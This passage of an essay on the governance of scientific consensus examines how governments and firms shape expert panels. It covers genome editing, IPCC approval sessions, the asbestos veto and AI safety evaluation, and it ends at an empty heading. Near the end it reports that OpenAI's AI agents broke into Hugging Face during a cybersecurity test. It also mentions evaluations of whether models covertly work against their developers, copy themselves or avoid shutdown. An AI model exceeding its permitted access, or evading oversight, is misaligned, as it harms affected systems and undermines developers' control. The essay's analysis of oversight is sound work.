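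Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of the incentive to manipulate the panel in April 2026, when they revised the deal so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. A fixed date is much harder to manipulate than a panel's opinion. It works better for a revenue split than for a safety ban, because the companies can divide revenue without knowing whether AGI has arrived.

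### How genome editing lost its consensus clause

In December 2015 scientists from several countries met in Washington to discuss editing the genes of human embryos, eggs or sperm, which would pass the changes on to later generations. The organisers' statement said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make a baby until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The Statement on Superintelligence also pairs a scientific condition with a public one.

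Later reports kept the condition about safety and weakened the other.

| Year | Source | What it asked of the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First international summit | Broad societal consensus |
| 2017 | US National Academies, *Human Genome Editing* | Continuing public participation |
| 2018 | Second international summit | Attention to societal effects |
| 2020 | International commission, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* | Extensive societal dialogue before a country decides |
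| 2023 | Third international summit | Continued public discussion and policy debate |

The National Academies' committee concluded in 2017 that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight and where parents had no reasonable alternative. It no longer required agreement across society. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis defended the 2015 wording that year, arguing that decisions about changing the human germline belong to everyone, not just scientists.

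The second summit opened in Hong Kong in November 2018, just after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. The organisers condemned his work and said it was still too early for trials, but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. This moved the discussion from whether to hold trials to how. In 2019 Baylis and 17 other scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of the editing technique, called in *Nature* for a temporary global moratorium. They wanted any country that later went ahead to establish first that it had broad societal consensus, so that demand continued outside the official reports.

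The case for calling this a refinement is fairly strong. Nobody had explained in 2015 which society had to agree, or how to measure agreement. Worldwide agreement might never come on a question that divides religions and political parties, and requiring it could let a small minority block a treatment that most people in a country wanted. The later reports gave the decision to national governments, which have legislatures and courts to settle such disputes. The 2020 commission also had a narrower job than the 2015 summit. Its sponsors asked it to work out a scientific pathway for countries that might want one, and left the moral question largely to others.

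Even so, dialogue and consensus are different requirements. A government that holds a year of public meetings has met the dialogue requirement and may go ahead, even if 80% of those who attend object. Under the 2015 condition, it would have had to stop. The reports removed the public's power to block the technique and left only a right to speak. This effectively dropped the condition rather than clarifying it, although the people responsible had defensible reasons and published them step by step.

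This hasn't yet led to false lifting. The organisers of the 2023 summit in London said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" because it hadn't been shown to be safe and effective enough and countries lacked the rules to govern it. Many countries also ban it by law, and those bans would stand whatever a summit said. The test will come if researchers solve the safety problems, because supporters could then cite the later reports and opponents the 2015 statement. If the 2015 organisers had specified a measure of consensus, such as a vote in each country's parliament, their successors would have had to either meet it or say plainly that they were abandoning it.

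## Government bargaining over scientific assessments

Scientists wrote the successive statements on genome editing, so they could change the wording themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body with 195 member countries, reviews published climate research every five to seven years, but government delegates must agree to each line of the summary. Although no ban depends on the result, anyone drafting a treaty on superintelligence might well copy the procedure.

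### From draft to approved summary

Governments elect a bureau to run each assessment. Under IPCC rules (2013), governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the bureau chooses them and can add people known for their publications. The authors write the chapters. Outside experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second.

While the authors work on the chapters, the co-chairs of the working group prepare the summary for policymakers, the only part most people read. Experts and governments review it alongside the second draft of the chapters. Governments then comment in writing on a revised version and send delegates to an approval session, where any delegate can object to any sentence. The authors are there to say whether a proposed change still matches the chapters. The Quaker United Nations Office (QUNO), which observes these sessions, says authors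 can refuse suggestions that mislead or compromise "the integrity of the science".

This power works better against false statements than against deletions. If a delegate wants to change "emissions doubled" to "emissions rose slightly", the authors can point to the data and refuse. If the delegate wants the sentence removed, the authors have a weaker argument, because the shortened summary would still be consistent with the chapters.

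After approving the summary, the delegates accept the full report without discussing it line by line. According to the IPCC (2024), authors can then make only minor corrections to the chapters and changes needed for consistency with the summary, and must list those changes in writing. So a chapter may change to fit wording that governments negotiated, but readers can use the list to see where it changed.

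The rules let the panel note substantial disagreements, so a single objection need not always block a sentence. In practice, delegates try to keep working until nobody objects. If each of the 195 governments had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a given sentence, all of them would accept it only 14% of the time. Summaries still get approved because most governments don't care much about most sentences.

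The procedure also allows an unusually good test for manipulation, which is to compare the draft summary with the approved one. The authors finish the chapters before the session starts, so new evidence can't explain any differences. Some differences are still innocent, since delegates also ask authors to clarify vague sentences.

### The missing graphs of 2014

In April 2014 representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin to consider the IPCC's report on cutting emissions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014*). The draft summary included figures showing emissions by country income group. One showed how emissions had grown over the previous decade in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. RealClimate (2014) reports that some governments had the income breakdown removed because it didn't suit every country.

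Developing countries said such graphs "would open the door" for industrialised countries to recast the argument about responsibility, according to The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report especially summary*. They had a point, because accurate graphs can make different countries look responsible. For example, country A might have a billion people and emit 100 units a year, twice as much as a decade ago, while country B has 200 million people and has emitted 60 units a year throughout. A graph of growth would make A look like the problem. A graph of emissions per person would show B emitting three times as much as A, and a graph of total emissions since 1900 might look even worse for B.

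Several of the report's authors discussed the episode in *Science* that July. In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) treated the choice of how to present data as political. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi called for better ways of categorising countries in a second article. In a third, Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, and Jan Minx described scientists as mapmakers, who work out the routes to different climate goals, and governments as navigators, who choose among them.

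Edenhofer wished governments had agreed on more, particularly on how well past climate policies had worked. But in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he said the report and its summaries were "firmly based on the science". He blamed the difficulty on "the entanglement of facts and values". The IPCC had partly recognised this entanglement by including two moral philosophers among the authors. One of them, John Broome, argues in *A philosopher at the IPCC* that people in rich countries should cut their emissions chiefly for moral reasons.

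The objection to the graphs was therefore partly honest, but deletion was a poor answer. The delegates could have put emissions per person and historical totals beside the disputed figures. Removing the breakdown left policymakers with less information about every country, which suited any government that wanted to avoid comparison. Specialists could still find the figures in the chapters and the Technical Summary.

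### Softening the text and shaping it earlier

Governments can also weaken a sentence without removing it. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia softened the 2023 summary of the whole sixth assessment. A year earlier, delegates and authors had argued at length over the phrase "losses and damages" and over proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight (Bomzan, 2022, *IPCC*). The wording of "losses and damages" matters because poor countries use a similar phrase when they ask rich countries for compensation.

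Some governments press for changes long before the approval session. In October 2021 the BBC and Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, reported on tens of thousands of leaked review comments on a draft about cutting emissions. A Saudi official wanted to remove language about the need for urgent action. An Australian official disputed a conclusion that closing coal plants was necessary, and Brazil and Argentina objected to passages about eating less meat. The BBC also said most government comments were constructive.

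These comments show what governments wanted but not whether they got it, since authors must consider comments but don't have to accept them. The IPCC publishes drafts, comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished, so the leak mainly made the lobbying public sooner.

A government that helps to choose the people or the topics may not need to ask for changes later. The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* says leaked American cables showed that the US had manoeuvred to get its candidate elected as a co-chair for the 2013–14 reports. Governments also approve the outline of each report. After a meeting in Hangzhou in early 2025, Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, complained that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in working documents, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése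 a globális klímaügynek* (2025). Authors can still discuss a subject if the term for it is struck from an outline, but they may be less likely to give it its own section.

*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how authors and co-chairs use tactics of their own. They choose what goes into the first draft, so governments start by bargaining over what the scientists selected.

### A timetable nobody can agree on

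Since 2024 governments have been unable to agree on when the IPCC should publish the three main reports of its seventh assessment, which cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways to cut emissions. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake". The next one finishes at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028, and governments disagree about whether all three reports should be ready by then.

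A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed the choice to four schedules, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | Reports ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
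| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so it would have only the first report under every option. Under the faster schedules, ministers would still get the other two before the final negotiations.

Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported publishing the second and third reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Kenya and China have also asked for more time. In *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, says a rushed process "wouldn't be inclusive". Scientists in poorer countries do the work unpaid, and some struggle to publish research in time for the IPCC to consider it. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, says some countries are using the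 debate as a "stalling tactic".

Each explanation may be right about some countries. But the group representing the least developed countries wants the reports in time for the stocktake, so the supporters of delay don't speak for all developing countries. Zambia suggested keeping the 2028 date but protecting participation by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support.

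Pairing an earlier date with more help could have distinguished governments worried mainly about inclusion from those that wanted to keep the reports out of the stocktake. The first group should be willing to accept the earlier date if it came with enough help, while the second would refuse. One proposal would have paid for two delegates from each eligible developing country instead of one. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. The proposal failed when governments couldn't agree on a budget, so nobody learned which of them would have accepted it.

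The Addis Ababa meeting overran, and some delegates from developing countries and small islands had to leave for their flights. Talks that continue until everyone agrees favour delegations that can afford to stay.

In April 2026 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided on a timetable before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that at an online session in early December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. If Skea was right about the deadline, the governments that wanted a later date have got it without having to persuade or outvote anyone, or dispute any scientific findings.

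### Scientists who wouldn't change the text

In late October 2025 governments spent five days trying to approve the summary of the seventh *Global Environment Outlook*, a report for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) by 287 scientists from 82 countries. UN rules required them to approve it by consensus. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*. Russia and Iran also objected, according to e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*.

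Robert Watson, who co-chaired the report, told the BBC that the United States skipped the meeting in Nairobi, then joined by teleconference at the very end to say that it couldn't agree with most of the report, according to Power Shift Africa's *EXPOSED*. If his account is accurate, an American official could help block the summary without debating any of the findings with the people who wrote them.

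The scientists refused to change their conclusions. UNEP published the full report with an executive summary, but without the negotiated summary that had accompanied every edition since 1997.

This kept the text intact but lost the report some political support. When the UN Environment Assembly met that December, delegates couldn't agree on how to reflect the report in their decisions, and they left it out of the decision on UNEP's medium-term strategy. Their ministerial declaration did welcome its launch, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) records. Some governments might have resisted the report even if they had approved a weaker summary, so the missing approval may not fully explain the disagreement.

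### Asbestos and the single objector

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer, according to the World Health Organization's cancer agency. Listing it under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, would let each country decide, with information about the risks, whether to accept imports. Exporters would have to respect that decision, but the treaty would not ban chrysotile.

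An expert committee reviews a chemical once countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted it. Australia, Chile and the European Union had all acted against chrysotile, and in 2005 the committee recommended listing it. But the parties make the final decision, and they can list a chemical only by consensus.

Parties to the Rotterdam Convention have repeatedly failed to agree on listing chrysotile asbestos since 2006. Canada, then an exporter, blocked the listing in the early years and held out in 2011 even after India said it would accept it. In 2012 Canada's government said it would stop objecting. By then Russia, the world's largest producer, had joined the treaty, and in 2013 it opposed the listing along with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe and others. The latest attempt, in May 2025, also failed. Listing requires consensus, so majority support isn't enough.

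Defenders of chrysotile say it is less dangerous than other kinds of asbestos and that workers can handle it safely. There is some evidence for the first claim, but neither is a good reason to refuse a listing, because a country that agreed with them could still import chrysotile after it was listed. The refusal mainly denies other countries a formal warning.

In 2023 a group of countries including Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed a second list, to which a three-quarters majority could add chemicals when consensus failed. The parties didn't adopt the proposal, which would have raised the number of objectors needed to block a chemical from one to about 42 if all of the roughly 165 parties voted. Preserving the whaling moratorium takes 23 of 89 governments, while a single government can keep chrysotile off the existing list.

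Vetoes don't always last. The 2025 meeting listed a formulation of the pesticide fenthion that parties had blocked for years. But winning over one opponent may achieve nothing if another takes its place, as happened with chrysotile.

### What governments have contested in AI

Governments have less control over the wording of the main international assessment of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. More than 30 countries, along with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated people to an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report had the final say over its content. Britain's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat, so the British government had a closer role than the others but no veto.

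The United States had supported the 2025 edition. According to press reports, it commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. Under a consensus rule, that refusal could have stopped publication or forced the writers to bargain. Instead, the report came out without American support. The American decision may have had little to do with the text, since the United States had also left the IPCC in January.

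Governments had more influence over the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. The panel reports every year, but its mandate excludes military uses of AI. This would make it hard for the panel to judge whether superintelligence was safe, because some of the gravest dangers would come from armies using it or losing control of it.

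In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's role. If the appointments had required consensus, either country could have blocked them. Governments have mostly bargained over who sits on the panel and what it may study, so critics of its reports will need to examine those choices as well as the text.

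### What a veto protects

A unanimity rule favors the status quo because a single objector can block a change. Countries already burn fossil fuels and trade in asbestos, so objectors at the IPCC and in Geneva have mostly used the rule to weaken or stop warnings. Under a ban on superintelligence, the same rule would let an objector stop a finding of safety.

A government whose companies had fallen behind in AI could use the familiar tools. It could ask to delete a sentence reporting that a control method had passed its tests, or to change "reliably" to "in some conditions". It could promote sceptical authors, argue that scientists from poorer countries needed more time, and delay the next assessment. Each request might sound reasonable, and the government could make them all without believing that the technology was dangerous.

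Some supporters of a ban would welcome any government being able to prolong it, because they think lifting it in error could be catastrophic and irreversible. That is a coherent position, but they should then defend this power openly, because telling the public that the ban lasts only until scientists agree would be misleading.

### The case for government approval

The IPCC defends government approval by arguing that governments can't easily dismiss findings they have approved. Its reports helped persuade countries to include the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement, and international courts have cited them. The line-by-line sessions also let officials question the authors directly, and can make the text clearer.

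Events since then suggest that this sense of ownership is real but limited. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait prevented a UN climate summit from officially recognising the report. According to The Conversation, they were concerned that their approval would look like an endorsement of the 1.5°C goal. So they took approval seriously, but still distanced themselves from a report whose summary governments had approved.

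Government ownership of a finding would matter more if the finding lifted a ban on superintelligence, because countries that rejected it might also reject the rules for what came next. The governments able to build the technology would be the ones whose support mattered most, and they would also have the strongest reasons to bargain over the text.

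## Safeguards against capture and the evidence for them

A delegate who wants a softer climate summary has to ask for it in front of other governments, and researchers can later compare the draft with the approved text. A payment from a company or foundation to an expert leaves no such record unless the expert has to disclose it. Almost every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*.

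### Disclosure

Disclosure is supposed to keep people from mistaking paid agreement for independent agreement. A panel member lists her grants, shares and consulting fees, and readers discount her opinion to allow for them.

Experiments suggest that people don't discount advice enough when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The guessers were warier, but their guesses still rose from about $17 to about $18. Advisers who have admitted a conflict may feel free to exploit it, or may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

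Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), found evidence for both explanations. It also found that people discounted biased advice better when they also saw unbiased advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a similar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse.

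Other experiments found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Most funded scientists aren't lying, so their audiences get no such signal.

Disclosure lets readers discount a conflicted expert's opinion, but under a consensus condition that expert's vote still counts as one of the 90 needed. Disclosure is more useful after the vote, because researchers can then compare how funded and unfunded members voted. Donors can hinder that comparison by paying members through an intermediary.

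### Exclusion and balance

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which judges whether substances cause cancer, doesn't let people with conflicts of interest take part in its verdicts. If it needs their knowledge, it can invite them as specialists, who answer questions but can't chair the meeting or write the text that interprets the cancer data. At its 2015 meeting on glyphosate, it gave this role to a scientist who drew a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund, so the rule also applies to people with ties outside industry.

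The US Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) allows panels that write treatment guidelines to include members with conflicts of interest if the panel can't do its work without them, but these members must be a minority. The chair should have no conflicts, and funders should have no part in writing the guideline.

The best evidence on how conflicts of interest affect votes comes from the FDA's committees on new drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The last column below applies her odds ratios to a drug that half of the members without ties would support.

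| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the drug, compared with members without ties | Share voting for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| The drug's maker and its competitors | 1.16 (could be chance) | 54% |
| The drug's maker only | 1.49 | 60% |
| A seat on the maker's advisory board, and no competitor's | 4.97 | 83% |

Ties to rival companies may cancel out, or people who work for several companies may depend less on each. The figures don't prove that money changed votes, because companies may invite scientists who already like their drugs onto their boards.

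An earlier study led by Peter Lurie, the critic of the FDA's GRAS proposal, found that excluding every conflicted member would usually have made FDA committee votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the result of any meeting it examined. Those committees vote by simple majority. Under a 90% rule, a drop in support from 91% to 88% would change the outcome.

Pham-Kanter's result seems to support balancing a panel with members who have opposing interests, but this works only if the interests really are opposed. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (2013) looked at panels that decided who counts as ill. On the panel that created the category "pre-hypertension", three makers of blood-pressure drugs each had ties to eight of the 11 members. The three companies compete for patients, but they all gain when more people count as patients.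 AI companies would likewise share an interest in lifting a ban on superintelligence.

Members who represent the public can also have industry ties. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies than to scientists with conflicts of interest.

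Excluding experts with conflicts of interest loses their expertise, and officials can bypass the exclusion with waivers. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that in 2006 the FDA regularly let committee members with conflicts serve if it decided that its need for them outweighed its concern about the conflict. Companies can also use a strict rule against the experts it is meant to protect. If any grant from a developer disqualified a scientist, a company could remove its most respected critic by funding her students. Setting a minimum disqualifying sum, or counting only money the expert asked for, would make that harder.

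### Separating the money from the results

Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute in Boston has received about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from makers of vehicles and engines. A committee of outside scientists, rather than industry, selects the studies. A second committee, which had no part in selecting them, reviews the results and publishes its criticisms with them. This prevents a funder from picking only researchers whose methods suit it, as the makers of heart drugs did, or from withholding unfavorable results.

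Its best-known test was the Harvard Six Cities study, which followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 the researchers reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other risks. The EPA used the finding to justify limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

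Harvard gave the data to the institute, which carmakers had helped to fund. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to reanalyse the data. In 2000 the team reported that the data were sound and put the difference at 28%, confirming a result that many in industry disliked. It also tested many other explanations and found that the link was stronger among people with less education.

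This is only one case, and the Harvard result may have been strong enough to survive any honest check. Funders also keep some power because they can stop paying. A reanalysis can also delay a decision. The EPA issued its limits without waiting, but under a consensus condition opponents could have demanded one reanalysis after another while the default stayed in place.

### Choosing experts by lot

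A minister who appoints a panel can fill it with supporters of lifting a ban. If officials instead draw 100 names at random from a field of 1,000 people, 400 of whom favour lifting it, the chance of getting 90 supporters is practically zero.

A lottery is less reliable when opinion is close to the threshold. If 920 of the 1,000 favour lifting the ban, a random panel of 100 still has about a 16% chance of falling short of 90 votes. If 880 favour it, too few for a 90% majority, the panel has about a 32% chance of reaching 90. Several panels, or a larger one, would reduce both errors.

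Governments rarely choose scientific panels this way, so the case for it rests mostly on arithmetic. The obvious way to cheat is to control the list of names, for example by listing only people who have trained frontier models. Refusals can also skew the panel. If half the supporters in a field are too busy to serve and every opponent accepts, the panel will be much more sceptical than the field.

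### Making experts argue

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967 that scientists should settle disputed facts in a kind of court. In the version a US government task force developed in 1976, each side would have an advocate who could cross-examine the other side's witnesses. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the result. They would rule only on facts and leave policy to politicians.

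A science court would expose a company that presented only the studies that favored it, since the other side could produce the rest. It would also make it harder to present a moral objection as a doubt about safety. But no government has fully tested the procedure. In 1977 Minnesota's governor offered a science court to farmers who opposed a high-voltage power line, but it never took place. The advocates on each side would need similar resources, and a court that must hear two sides might make 300 dissenters look equal to the rest of their field.

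In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and say beforehand which results would count against them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), for which it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

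The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups, which was roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

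So people arguing in good faith may not reach a consensus, at least not quickly. The exercise did produce a list of the evidence each side thought relevant, which a regulator could use. But a participant could game the exercise by naming only evidence that will never exist.

### A right to look

Independent experts need data that companies would rather not share. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for studies of risks to society. A national regulator approves the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A platform can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative.

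Article 40 improves on Meta's election project, in which the company decided what the academics could do. The right to non-public data took full effect only in October 2025, so there is little research to judge it by. The European Commission has enforced a related duty to share public data, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. But Article 40 doesn't give outsiders a right to examine an AI model that a company hasn't released.

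People who test released models without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued, because companies' terms of service often forbid the techniques they need. In 2024, more than 200 researchers asked AI companies for a "safe harbor" that would protect responsible testing (ReadWrite, *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*). *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) also calls for a shared system for reporting flaws and rewards for people who find them. Software companies already offer such protections and rewards to people who report security holes.

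A safe harbour would stop a company from deciding who may criticise its products. The company could still weaken it through its definition of "good faith", and a criminal could claim to be a researcher. An independent body that registered testers would reduce both problems.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

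In October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have offices and can use most internal systems, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

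OpenAI's terms, announced in November, are stricter. Six people from Apollo Research will work there for four months to check whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may talk to. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a separate project that lasts only six weeks.

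Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Employees may hesitate to talk even when the rules permit it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

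Embedded evaluators have a short record. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says the three had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. They still gave the public an account of the attack that OpenAI hadn't written. Nobody has tested whether such a team would find something a company was trying to hide.

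### Who pays and appoints the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. As late as 5 October, they also sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. An evaluator that expects to negotiate with a company again next year has a reason to soften its criticism.

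The problem is worse when the company pays for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is funding an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better but doesn't exist yet. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

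Nonprofit evaluators that refuse company money can instead be suspected of leaning toward findings of danger. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, says many of them grew with donations from effective altruists worried about extinction. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and the terms the company published a month later don't remove that objection. An evaluator could therefore face pressure from a company to find a system safe and from its donors to find it dangerous.

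From 2028, an Illinois law will require a yearly independent audit of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The developer hires the auditor. It also writes much of the standard, so a developer that promises little will find the audit easier to pass.

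The technology trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). Bramwell (2026) says in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes doesn't exist. The maximum fine of $3 million per violation is 0.6% of the annual revenue at which these duties start to apply.

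An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they visited polluted less.

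This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most safeguards because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. But the researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. Rechecking works better for smoke than for AI, because a second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again but may have no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

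### Ending a ban on time

People who want to prolong a ban benefit when nobody has said what would end it. Regulators can guard against this by publishing the tests for ending the ban before anyone knows the results. Some evidence from medicine suggests that this restrains the people who run tests. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart trials funded by one US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, two of 25 did. Other things also changed over those years, but some of the earlier successes probably came from choosing the outcome after seeing the results.

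A fixed test also binds opponents, but only if the law specifies what happens when it is passed. The International Whaling Commission's procedure for setting catch limits did well in its trials, but member governments still refused to use it. Developers can train a model to pass a published test, so part of the test should stay secret. Opponents can try to get an impossible test adopted at the start.

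A review date forces a decision that opponents would otherwise put off, but deadlines also have drawbacks. US drug reviewers work to target dates, and Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. A safer rule would require a decision and reasons by the date, but would allow the decision to be a refusal.

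Naming a decision-maker makes it possible to hold someone responsible. American courts can order a federal agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed a decision the law requires. Nobody could order the whaling commission to act, where every member shared responsibility for the missed deadline. But whoever appoints the official gains power over the outcome, so the official should have to follow the panel's verdict or publish reasons that a court can review.

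The law can also require objectors to say what would satisfy them, and trade law contains a version of this duty. A country that restricts an import because the evidence is insufficient must look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Japan banned certain fruits until exporters had shown, for each variety, that fumigation killed the codling moth, a pest. In 1999 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found that Japan had not met this duty. The ruling took a complaint from the United States and years of litigation, and the duty applies to governments, not individual scientists. A panel could impose something similar by asking objectors to register in advance the tests that would satisfy them.

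### A design for a ban on superintelligence

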